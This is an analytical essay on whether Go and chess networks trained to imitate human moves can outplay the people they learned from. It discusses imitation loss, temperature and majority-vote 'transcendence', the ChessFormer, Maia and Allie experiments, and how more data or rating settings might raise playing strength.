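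Consider a position with two reasonable moves, A and B. B is better, but 70% of strong players choose A. Suppose a player goes on to win 45% of games after A and 55% after B. Three networks that draw their moves at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would do as follows:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Loss | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
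| 10% | 90% | 1.64 | 54% |

The best predictor is the weakest player of the three. Training moves the probability of A toward 70%, so a network that started out playing B more often would end up playing A more often. Training doesn't use the results of the games, so the loser's moves count as much as the winner's. A program that always played its most probable move would do even worse here, because it would choose A every time.

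The formula itself does not tie a network to human strength. Silver and colleagues used the same formula to train AlphaGo Zero and a comparison network of identical design that learned from KGS games. The comparison network was trained to match the human's move in each position, while AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to match how often its own search had explored each move. The search usually favoured much stronger moves than the network did unaided, so AlphaGo Zero's network was learning from play better than its own, and that play improved as the network did. The human moves in the KGS records stayed the same however long the comparison network trained.

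The comparison network also learned something from results, because it was trained to predict each game's winner. But Silver and colleagues gave errors in predicting the winner only a hundredth of the weight of errors in predicting moves, and predicting the winner trains the network to judge positions, not to choose moves.

### What more games and a better network would fix

The human target is one of four things that hold these networks back, and the other three would respond to more data or a better network:

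| Limit | With unlimited human games | With unlimited games and a perfect network |
|---|---|---|
| The target is human play, mistakes included | Remains | Remains |
| The network fits rare positions badly | Shrinks | Disappears |
| The network must do a player's reading in one pass | Remains | Disappears, if "perfect" allows unlimited computation |
| The network's own errors lead to unfamiliar positions | Shrinks | Disappears against opponents like those in the data |

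A model that copied human play perfectly would repeat the mistakes that most players share, such as move A above, and would make occasional slips as often as people do. Facebook AI reported that its own Go program confirmed an earlier finding from AlphaZero that even the best professionals play many suboptimal moves.

Real networks copy human play imperfectly, and errors in rare positions barely raise the loss they are trained to minimize. Suppose a certain kind of fight accounts for one position in 10,000. Every strong player finds the only move that works, but the network gives that move a probability of 1%. The loss in that position is 4.6, which adds less than 0.0005 to the average loss, yet the network will lose nearly every game that the fight decides.

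Ladders, the long diagonal chases that beginners learn to read early, show how persistent such gaps can be. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) described Facebook's open version of AlphaZero, which learned from about 20 million games against itself. The program still made mistakes late in training on 100 ladder positions that the team collected. Quadrupling its search reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. The team suspected that the network was memorising particular ladders instead of learning how ladders work.

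A much harder example is problem 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. The position contains very unusual shapes, and the fights require exact play. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's development, the Go programs of the time, including those built since AlphaZero, almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. The programs built since AlphaZero were self-taught, so human data can't have caused their failures. A human-trained network, with far fewer games to learn from, should have more gaps of this kind.

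Reading ahead is a separate difficulty, because a network without search does the same fixed amount of computation before every move. A professional may recapture a stone in two seconds and then spend twenty minutes on the next move. To predict that next move reliably, the network needs some shortcut to the result of those twenty minutes.

Carlson also tested in chess whether a strong program's search results improve a network's predictions of human moves. They improved predictions by 2.3% for players rated 2,800 to 2,900 on the chess server Lichess, 5.1% for those rated 2,900 to 3,000, and 9.6% for those above 3,000. The improvement was largest, at 41%, in positions where the network's top move failed tactically and the human avoided it. Stronger players' moves seem to depend more on calculation that the network has not done.

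Carlson's Go results support the same conclusion, and they also distinguish the effect of calculation from that of anything professionals learned from programs. The improvement was 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and 2.2% for games from 2025, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the improvement came mainly from professionals repeating memorised program moves, it should have been much larger in 2025.

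Self-taught networks have this limit too. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search still made their final program about 200 Elo points stronger, whereas further search would add nothing if the network had fully learned the results of reading ahead. More human games would not remove the limit, because the network would still have only one pass to work out each move. A larger network could do more in that pass, but nobody knows how large it would have to be to match a professional's reading.

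### How small errors can add up

A network trained on human game records learns only from positions that people reached. When the network plays, its own moves help determine which positions come next. A slightly odd move can lead to a position that strong players rarely reach, where the network has had fewer training examples and is more likely to make another odd move.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a player makes T moves in a game, and a copy departs from the player's choice with probability ε at each move in familiar positions. If departures had no after-effects, the copy would average εT of them per game. In the worst case, the copy gets every move after its first departure wrong. A first departure at move t then leads to T − t + 1 errors, and adding these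 up over the game, each weighted by ε, gives about εT²/2. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the copy would average about five errors per game in the worst case, instead of 0.1.

One remedy is to ask experts what they would do in the positions the learner itself reaches. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this approach, whose best-known version is the DAgger algorithm. Under favourable conditions, it makes errors grow in proportion to the game's length rather than to its square. In Go, it would mean showing professionals the network's own games and asking what they would have played. The network would learn how to recover from its mistakes, but it would still be learning human moves.

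The squared growth is also a worst case, and errors probably accumulate more slowly in Go. Game records are full of mistakes and of people's attempts to recover from them. Many of the games AlphaGo's network learned from were handicap games, in which one side started well behind. A network that has slightly worsened its position has therefore trained on somewhat similar positions.

A different bound applies when only the final result counts. Let K be the divergence term from the loss, summed over all the copy's moves in an average game. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that the copy's chance of winning differs from that of the humans it imitates by at most √(K/2), provided both face the same opponents. This bound has no factor of squared game length. To guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points, K must be 0.02 or less, which is 0.0002 per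 move over 100 moves. Present networks are probably well above that, so the bound barely limits how strong they could be.

It does settle what happens in the ideal case. If K is zero, the copy wins exactly as often as the people it learned from, neither more nor less. (For this to hold, the copy must draw its moves at random from its probabilities, and it must see the whole game so far, so that it can stay consistent with one style and level of play.)

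The condition about opponents matters against AlphaZero, whose moves would soon lead to positions that hardly ever arose between humans before 2014. Even a model that copies humans very well might have few similar examples to draw on. A professional would also find these positions strange but could take time to read ahead.

### Better prediction can go with weaker play

Predicting human moves and playing well are different skills, so a program can keep getting stronger without getting better at predicting professionals. Tian and colleagues tested versions of ELF OpenGo saved throughout its training on 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. The program's agreement with the professionals rose quickly to about 46%, then levelled off at around step 125,000 of 1.5 million, or 8% of the way through training.

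Its strength kept rising long after that. It matched an earlier prototype after about a million steps, and by the end it was winning 60% of their games. The prototype was already far beyond human level. It had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fifth.

ELF OpenGo's result shows that most of the climb from strong play to superhuman play can happen without any improvement in predicting professionals' moves. The program's choices may have kept changing while its rate of agreement stayed flat, because it gained matches where it discovered what the professionals already knew and lost about as many where it found something better. It never trained on human games, so its 46% agreement doesn't show how accurately a network trained on them could predict professionals' moves, or how well that network could play.

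Silver and colleagues compared training on human games with self-play more directly. Their human-trained network predicted 60.4% of human moves in its KGS test, more than any earlier network. It was also better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. Yet when each network guided a search, the self-taught program overtook the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The two networks had the same design, so neither a poor architecture nor a lack of search explains why the better predictor played worse.

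### Does predicting an expert take more skill than being one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that human ability does not limit what a predictor can learn. He was writing about language models, but *Planning in LLMs* notes that AlphaGo's human-trained network had the same kind of training target, with moves in place of words. His argument should therefore apply to Go too.

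Yudkowsky mainly argues that predicting something can be much harder than producing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a reader has to factor it, which may be practically impossible. Similarly, someone who could foresee exactly which errors you will make would have to understand both you and the subject very well. An actress with that ability would make your errors when playing you on stage, without being as error-prone as you are. Prediction is also harder because a writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in one quick pass per word.

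This is consistent with the derivation above. The loss is lowest when q equals p, but matching p exactly may take a lot of knowledge, and better predictions still lower the loss after the network can play as well as a 9-dan professional. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same reasoning against the common belief that a model that learns from text cannot become smarter than the smartest human authors.

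For example, two Go positions might look almost identical. In the first, a tempting capture works, and 95% of 9-dan professionals would play it. In the second, a distant stone makes the capture fail at the end of a 25-move sequence. Thirty per cent of the professionals would see this and play elsewhere, but the rest would capture anyway. A perfect predictor must give the capture a probability of 95% in the first position and 70% in the second. To do that reliably in positions it has never seen, it has to detect that the distant stone matters and estimate how many professionals will notice.

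Most 9-dans couldn't do that at a glance, so Yudkowsky is right that predicting moves demands more than playing like one of them. But very little of the extra knowledge would show in the predictor's own moves. It would still capture most of the time in both positions, and always if it played its most probable move. The only visible difference would be the drop in its probability of capturing, from 95% to 70%.

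Existing networks already show a milder version of this split between prediction and playing strength. The best predict strong players' moves at least as well as Aja Huang, an amateur 6 dan, did, but without search they play clearly worse than he does.

KataGo's human-trained model plays below its ability when it imitates weaker players. The KataGo release notes show its predictions for players of different ranks in the same position. Set to imitate a 20 kyu, the model predicts a simple move that follows the opponent's last stone. Set to 9 dan, it predicts a move at a precise weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best on the board. The same network produces both moves, but a user who saw only its 20-kyu games would have no way of knowing that it could find the stronger one.

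Go also lacks much of what makes Yudkowsky's hardest examples hard. Whoever wrote the list of primes knew the factors before writing down the product, but the reader sees only the product. A Go player has no such hidden answer, because the whole position is on the board. The player's main advantages over the network are time to think and opening lines prepared at home. Predicting a professional may therefore require a network to match everything professionals can work out and to model well where they go wrong, but it doesn't require solving problems that no professional could solve.

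It is less certain that a real network learns even that much. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. A network with limited capacity will learn whatever improves its predictions most for the capacity it uses. When people make the same mistake for the same reason, predicting it may take the least capacity if the network reproduces their reasoning without separately learning the right answer. When a mistake is a random slip, even a perfect predictor can predict only how often such slips occur.

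Nesov expects that a small amount of extra training could make a human-trained model superhuman. In the pair of positions above, such training could build on knowledge the model already has, because a good predictor must already represent that the capture fails. The model would have much less relevant knowledge where professionals all made the same misjudgement. For example, before AlphaGo, they almost never invaded a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game. A network could predict that perfectly by learning that the move was rare, and also learning that the move was good would not lower its loss.

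## When can a copy beat every player it learned from?

A perfect copy of human players is limited to their results only if it picks moves at random, in proportion to the probabilities it predicts. Go networks that play without search usually play the move they rate most probable instead. This can make a network stronger than every player in its training data, even though it has learned nothing more.

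### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A network that matches these percentages and samples its moves from them is right 40% of the time, like a typical player. If it always plays its most probable move instead, it is right every time, because each mistake is less probable than the best move.

In another position, 70% of players make the same tempting mistake and 30% find the best move. A network that always plays its most probable move makes the mistake every time, so it does worse here than a typical player, who is right 30% of the time.

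Between these two ways of choosing lies a range of settings, which programmers control with the temperature T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q_T(a) = q(a)^(1/T) / Σ q(b)^(1/T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. As T falls toward zero, all the probability moves to the most probable move. In the two positions above, the network finds the best move this often:

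| Temperature | Mistakes scattered over six moves | Most players make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature therefore removes random errors, which differ from player to player, but makes the network repeat shared errors every time. Whether it helps over a whole game depends on how often each kind of position comes up. If a share w of positions are like the first and the rest are like the second, the most probable move is right in a share w of them, while a typical player is right in 0.3 + 0.1w. The network does better than the typical player when w is above one third. If the best player finds the best move 60% of the time in both kinds of position, w has to be above 60% for the network to beat that player.

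### The theorem

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, stated the general condition and gave the effect its name. They consider k players, where f_i(a|s) is the probability that player i chooses move a in position s. A model that learns from equal amounts of everyone's play, and learns perfectly, ends up with the average of these probabilities, f̄ = (1/k) Σ f_i. Each move earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and R(f) is the average reward of playing according to f over a set of test positions. Transcendence means that the model's reward is higher than the best player's:

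R(model) > max R(f_i)

At temperature 1, the model can't beat every player it learned from. Its reward is the average of the players' rewards, (1/k) Σ R(f_i), which can't be higher than the best player's reward.

A lower temperature can let the model beat the best player it learned from. Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens at every temperature below some threshold if and only if the model would beat that player by always choosing its most probable move. They describe always choosing that move as a majority vote among the players, but the move only needs more votes than any other, like the one with 40% in the example.

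The theorem does not show that the vote picks good moves, but Zhang and colleagues also worked out two cases in which it does. In the first, a single teacher knows the best move in every position but sometimes plays a random one. The copy drops the random moves and so plays better than its teacher. In the second, each player is perfect in one part of the game and plays at random elsewhere. In any position, one specialist votes for the best move and the other players' votes are spread across many moves, so the best move gets the most votes.

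The best move can win by a very small margin. With 100 players and 250 legal moves, it gets about 1.4% of the vote and every other move gets about 0.4%. If just two of the 99 non-specialists always chose the same wrong move, that move would get more votes than the best one. Shared errors of this size are likely to be common, because weak Go players choose moves that look good to people who have learned roughly the same things, rather than moving at random.

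The proofs also assume unlimited data, a network that can fit anything, and players who all face the same positions. The last assumption fails early in real games. After about move 15, nearly every chess position is new, so there are no other players' choices to count. The network has to use similar positions to estimate how the vote would have gone, and its mistakes can weaken its play more than the vote improves it.

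### Chess players capped at 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500

Chess already had an accidental example in Maia, a family of networks built to play like people. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) describes nine versions, trained on over 100 million games from the server Lichess. Each learned from players near one rating, from 1,100 to 1,900, and plays above that rating. They play without search, according to the project's code page, *maia chess*. Zhang and Malach (2024) say in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the later work, that the version trained on players rated 1,100 to 1,200 consistently performs at around 1,500, and that this observation was their main inspiration.

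Anderson and colleagues compare playing the 1,100 version of Maia to playing a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to average out. But when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as letting the queen be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. Some of the worst mistakes in chess are therefore common enough that averaging doesn't remove them.

To test the idea directly, Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers of about 50 million parameters, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, on Lichess games from 2023. The number in each name is the highest player rating in that model's training data. Each model predicts the next character of a game written as text. It is not given the board, the players' ratings or the rules, and it loses if it fails to produce a legal move in five tries. Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of the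 chess engine Stockfish, which the researchers had rated at 1,552, 1,842 and 2,142 by having them play Maia on Lichess.

The models played at temperatures from 0.001, where they nearly always choose the most probable continuation, up to 1.5, where their choices are more random than the players' own. Only at low temperatures did any of them pass the cap on its training data. At 0.001 they all ended up at much the same strength:

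| Model | Highest rating in its data | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Gain over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | 1,000 | about 1,450 to 1,500 | 450 to 500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | 1,300 | about 1,500 | about 200 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | 1,500 | about 1,500 | none |

A gain of 450 points means ChessFormer 1000 should score about 93% against the best players it learned from. The ratings are approximate, because 300 games leave a fair margin of error and the scale is tied to human players through Maia. ChessFormer 1500 didn't beat the best players in its data, but it did better than its last column suggests. The cap is a maximum, so most players in its data were weaker than 1,500, and a model that plays at 1,500 beats their average.

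To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average estimated chance of winning | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
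|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

Lowering the temperature gained about two percentage points per move on average, but the gain was very uneven. In most positions the temperature made little difference, while in a few the low temperature saved more than five points, often by avoiding a blunder. A player who makes two or three serious blunders in a game gains a lot by avoiding them. The model still missed Stockfish's first choice seven times in ten, so although it blundered less, it was nowhere near a master.

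### Why did the strongest group add nothing?

Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's result to a lack of diversity in its data. In their account, a 1,000-rated player is roughly a 1,500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, so averaging many of them produces something like a 1,500-rated player. But a 2,000-rated player differs from a 1,500-rated player mostly in knowledge rather than in random mistakes, and averaging 1,500-rated players can't supply that knowledge.

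They checked this by measuring how much players' choices varied in common positions. As they expected, the variation was largest in the data capped at 1,000 and smallest in the data capped at 1,500. This is fairly weak support, because common positions come mostly from the opening and the endgame and almost entirely exclude the middle game, where many blunders happen. Variation also isn't the same as error, since two players who choose different sound openings vary just as much as two who make different mistakes.

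All three models in the table of ratings finished near 1,500, but their small size and text format alone don't explain that limit. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) had a new chess network play 200 games against each of several older ones, with both sides always choosing their most probable legal move. The new network beat ChessFormer 1500 by 363 Elo points, but it beat Chess-GPT, which is the same size as ChessFormer 1500 and also reads games as characters, by only 166. Judging by these results against a common opponent, Chess-GPT is about 200 points stronger than ChessFormer 1500, though differences in training could explain part of the gap.

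Nobody seems to have repeated the gain with much stronger players. Badanin's network is the obvious candidate, since it learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1,800. It scored 1,837, but that rating is based on Stockfish's adjustable strength setting and isn't equivalent to a Lichess rating, so we can't tell from it whether the network plays better or worse than the people it learned from.

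Badanin's experiments with individual players are more informative. He trained a stronger version of his network further on games by players rated 2,200 and above, then made 14 copies and trained each on the games of a single top player. All 14 stayed within 40 Elo points of the version they started from. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, moved closest to its player's style and lost the most strength, falling from 1,890 to 1,850. If the teachers' mistakes held these networks back, the copy of Nakamura should have been much stronger than a network trained on many good amateurs. At this level the main limit seems to be how much chess a network can work out without looking ahead, and neither better teachers nor a more reliable vote among them removes it.

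### Votes among Go programs

Before AlphaGo, Go researchers studied voting among programs. In *Multi-agent Team Formation*, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe had several different programs each propose a move, and the team played the move with the most votes. This mixed team did better than a team of copies of the strongest program, which did better than a single copy.

Copies of one program can choose different moves because the program's search involves chance. Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues used this in *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* to separate two sources of error. Each program is biased in how it rates moves, and each run adds some random variation to those ratings. Voting among copies cancels the variation but leaves the bias, so a team of copies keeps making mistakes in a fixed share of positions however large it gets. A team of different programs approaches perfect play as it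 grows, if each program's bias is independent of the others' and at least slightly favors the better moves.

Human Go players fall between these two teams. They are different people, but they share some biases because they studied the same professional games and standard corner sequences. Go's many legal moves may help them. *The power of teams that disagree* (2015) proves that, under its model of diversity, a mixed team does better as the number of possible moves increases, because two players who both make a mistake are less likely to choose the same wrong move. That should favour Go over chess, but probably not by much, since good players seriously consider only a handful of moves in either game.

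Outside games, too, votes and averages reliably beat the typical member of a group but do not reliably beat its best member. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, finds ample evidence in earlier research for the first claim, but only some evidence that a group can beat its best member. Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of voting. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three language models voted on how prediction markets should resolve, and their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. The vote improved on single models by about one percentage point, compared with the nine or so expected if the errors had been independent.

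### Two routes besides the vote

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a model can surpass its sources. The first is the vote, which the paper calls skill denoising. The second is skill selection, in which the model follows whoever is competent in each area. The third is skill generalisation, in which the model combines pieces of knowledge that no single source has all of.

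They tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world, each from a mixture of true and false beliefs. A language model learned from the paragraphs and then had to complete facts such as where a person died. Because the world was fictional, the model could not have known any of it beforehand.

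**Denoising** requires that the experts' errors be independent. In this experiment, each expert believed a randomly chosen falsehood in place of each fact they didn't know. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. Human players' errors in a Go position are unlikely ever to be scattered this randomly.

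**Selection** can work even when non-experts all share a misconception, as long as experts speak more about what they know. Take two experts, a and b. Let r_a and r_b be their rewards on a given question, and let g_a and g_b be the shares of the training examples on that question that each of them wrote. Abreu and colleagues show that a model which simply reproduces the mixture can beat both only if, averaged over the questions,

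(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0

For a copy to beat every expert it learned from without lowering the temperature, whoever is better on a question must tend to have written more about it. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time in their own half of the subject and 30% in the other half, so that each is right 60% of the time overall. If each wrote 90% of the material in their own half, the mixture is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time. If both wrote equally about everything, the mixture would be right 60% of the time, no better than either expert.

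The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a were better than b on every question and also wrote more about every question, the product would always be positive. The mixture would still do worse than a, because it would include b's answers.

In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to writing about areas they knew. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

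**Generalisation** means answering questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know where a person died and another might know who governs that place, but neither knows who governs the place where the person died. To answer, the model has to store the facts in a form it can chain together. Abreu and colleagues argue that training favours this when chaining is simpler than memorising the two-step answers, which means the number of worked two-step examples in the training data must exceed the number of single facts plus a fixed amount for the chaining itself.

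Their data had 80,000 such examples against 54,500 single facts, so the condition held unless that cost was very large. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that crossed two experts' areas, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording raised this to 37%. When the researchers let the model write down the intermediate answer first, it answered over 60% correctly. They point out that writing the step down turns the task back into selection, since at least one expert knows the answer to each half.

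Two years earlier, Cunningham (2023) gave a similar list in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* and set out several standards of success. Under the strictest, the model must do better than a group that answers every question with the best answer any member has. Cunningham argues that averaging and specialisation can beat the best individual but can't meet this standard. To meet it, a model has to fill gaps between people's knowledge, see patterns that people miss, or use knowledge that people have but cannot state.

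Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. Self-taught Go programs did find such moves, so these three routes don't explain the part of AlphaZero's strength that came from discovery.

### What each route could add in Go

No one has measured these routes in human Go, so the estimates here are inferred from the chess results, the simulations and what is known about Go networks.

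Amateur games probably offer the largest gain from voting, because weak players overlook immediate captures and misread short fights at different moments. If a network trained on 10-kyu games gained around 450 points, as ChessFormer 1000 did, it would improve by two ranks at the 230 points per rank that Silver and colleagues estimated for amateur dan players. Weaker players' ranks are probably closer together on the Elo scale, so the gain might be three or four ranks. The network would then be stronger than everyone it learned from, but it would still lose to an ordinary club player.

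With stronger players, there are fewer mistakes for the vote to remove, and the network's own shortcomings matter more. AlphaGo's human-trained network played well below even the weakest players it learned from, who were 6 dan, so the vote evidently helped less than imperfect copying and not reading ahead hurt. For a network of that kind, the gain and the loss should cancel out at some level below 6 dan, much as they seem to have done near a rating of 1,500 for ChessFormer. A better network would raise that level.

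If a model learns from top professional games, even a small gain over the players in the data would matter, because the model would then beat every human. Professionals do make random errors, particularly when they have only 30 seconds to read out a fight. If a network could reproduce their judgement and reading, a vote among them would avoid most of these errors and should be stronger than any one of them. But the vote would also keep every belief they shared, including the mistaken ones. The quality of professional moves stayed flat for a long time before AlphaGo, which suggests that professionals shared many of the weaknesses that separated them from AlphaZero. If so, voting could plausibly lift a very good copy somewhat above the best human of 2013 but would leave most of the 1,500-point gap.

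Combining specialists looks more promising at first. Takemiya Masaki was famous for his centre-oriented openings, Lee Sedol for his fighting and Lee Chang-ho for his endgames. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three such players each lose 5 points a game to perfect play in their best phase and 10 in each of the other two, for a total of 25. A network that played the opening, the fighting and the endgame like the right specialist would lose only 15. Two handicap stones are worth about 18 points, so this 10-point gain would make the network roughly one stone stronger than any of the three.

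But selection works only where the specialist supplies more of the examples, which is true of some parts of Go more than others. Players choose their openings, so Takemiya's favourite positions appear mostly in games by people who understand them. Fighters also seek out fights, although half the moves in those fights come from opponents who may have wanted to avoid them. Selection is weakest in the endgame, because nearly everyone who doesn't resign has to play one, whether they are good at it or not. Lee Chang-ho's endgame moves therefore get no extra weight, and the model would favour them only where other professionals' mistakes were spread across different moves.

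Playing the opening like one person and the endgame like another requires only selection, because some human knew the right move each time. Generalisation would be needed when a single move depends on two kinds of knowledge at once. For example, a capture in one corner may work only if a ladder runs safely across the board, and that may depend on exactly where an opening stone was placed 80 moves earlier. If one group of players understands the opening and another the capture, a network could learn both from their separate games and find a move that neither group would have played. Abreu and colleagues' model combined knowledge in this way in about a third of cases when it had to answer at once, as a policy network without search does, and in more than half when it could write down the step in between.

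## Would more human games, or a request for stronger play, raise the ceiling?

Nesov expects a small amount of tuning to work because the model would already have learned internal features, such as whether a group of stones is alive, that help it predict many different players. Tuning would then only have to change how these features affect its choice of move, which should take far fewer examples than learning them did. If he is right, networks trained on human games have been weak mainly because there are too few games.

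### Can cheap tuning bring out hidden skill?

Research on chess gives some support to the idea that tuning can take little effort. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a successor to the Maia networks that covers all skill levels with one network by taking the players' rating category as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Then they trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and the rating setting made almost no difference to their accuracy. This suggests that the network's internal state still represents threats that Maia-2 fails to answer at a low rating.

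Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's final layer, which holds about 8% of its parameters. The share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest rating band, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% in the band from 1,800 to 1,999. The higher band had little left to gain because the training target was the move that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting. The experiment shows that retraining a small part of a model can make it use skill at lower settings that it already has at higher ones. Nesov's argument depends on tuning that makes a model better than its best setting. Each retrained layer was also specialised in a single concept and lost much of its improvement on the others.

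In the closest experiment in Go, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's human-trained policy network further by having it play earlier versions of itself and rewarding it for winning. The tuned network beat the original in more than 80% of games, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. The original was rated 1,517, which puts the tuned network at about 1,760, far below any professional. This suggests that a network trained on as much data as AlphaGo's has no superhuman ability that is easy to bring out, but it doesn't refute Nesov, whose model would start from many more games.

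### What would more games fix?

More human games would help the model with rare positions and make memorising harder, but they wouldn't correct mistakes that human players share or remove the limits of choosing a move in a single pass through the network.

The difference between a network's accuracy on its training games and on new ones gives a rough estimate of how much extra games would help. The human-trained network that Silver and colleagues built for comparison with AlphaGo Zero predicted 62.0% of moves in its training games and 60.4% in the KGS test set. With unlimited training games, the two figures would converge, probably somewhere in between, so a network of that size should gain less than 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy could improve by more than that in rare positions, and a bigger network could make better use of the extra games.

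In chess, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million human games, nearly 570 times as many as AlphaGo's policy network had (*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2025). The games were blitz, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Training on half as many games lowered Allie's accuracy at predicting moves by one percentage point, while doubling the size of the network raised it by only 0.3 points. The team concluded that the supply of games was the main constraint.

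If each doubling of the data also added a point of accuracy in Go, which is a generous assumption, a thousandfold increase (about ten doublings) would add ten points. Among AlphaGo's networks of different widths, 1.3 points of accuracy came with about 220 Elo points of strength. At that rate, ten points would add about 1,700 Elo and bring AlphaGo's human-trained network to around 3,200. That is professional strength, but about 400 points below the best humans of 2013. The real gain would probably be smaller, because extra data usually helps less as the dataset grows, and because variation in people's choices limits how accurately any network can predict their moves. Also, once a network plays well, better accuracy no longer reliably indicates greater strength.

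### How many human games are there?

Professional games are scarce. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Barratt and Pan, 2019) used 53,000 of them, and the larger collections from around 2014 held 75,000 to 81,000. Adding the 160,000 games by strong KGS amateurs that AlphaGo trained on gives roughly 240,000 games, or about 45 million positions. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games against itself, about 120 times as many.

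People played far more games than these on the internet, though nobody seems to have published a total. If, as a guess, servers worldwide averaged 100,000 games a day in the decade before 2014, they hosted about 365 million. Most would have been between weaker players, but if one in a hundred was between strong amateurs, that would still be 3.6 million games, more than 20 times as many as AlphaGo was trained on. Part of Nesov's imaginary collection may therefore have existed, although much of it was probably never in a public archive. Professional games don't exist in comparable numbers.

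In Gietelink Oldenziel's version of the question, the model trains on the same games over and over. Allie went through its games about 40 times. Stopping after about 20 passes made little difference to the final model, but removing half the games caused that one-percentage-point drop in accuracy. New games therefore still helped after more repetition had almost stopped helping.

Go's rules don't change when the board is rotated or reflected, so programmers can easily turn each recorded position into eight. A network then doesn't have to learn the same corner sequence separately for every corner, but the extra positions add no decisions that the players didn't already make.

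### Asking for a stronger player

A model that receives each player's rating during training can learn how choices change with strength. The user can then set the rating, including to one that no human has reached if the input allows it.

| Model | Highest setting | Evidence near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 (chess) | "2,000 or above" | no setting for a player beyond its data |
| Maia-3 (chess) | 5,000 | predicts players above 2,800 less accurately |
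| Allie (chess) | 3,000 | plays at about 2,260 when set to 2,500 |
| KataGo's human model (Go) | 9 dan, or professionals of a chosen year | falls short of top players without search |

*Maia-2* (2024) describes a network trained on 169 million games, about a thousand times as many as AlphaGo had. Its highest rating category has no upper limit, so the model treats a player rated 2,000 the same as the world champion.

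Maia-3 is more flexible. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives its rating input as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for "weak" and one for "strong". For a rating k, the mixture is

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A request for a rating of 4,000 therefore gives the network 20% of "weak" and 80% of "strong". No human is rated that high, so no human game had that mixture, and the network has to extend whatever pattern it learned at lower ratings.

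The pattern already weakens within the range of real players' ratings. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which was trained on Lichess blitz games with equal weight given to all skill levels. Carlson found that the model predicts between 62% and 63% of moves by players rated 2,500 to 2,800, but only 60% to 61% by players above that. These figures measure prediction rather than playing strength, and nobody seems to have published a rating match for Maia-3 at a setting of 4,000.

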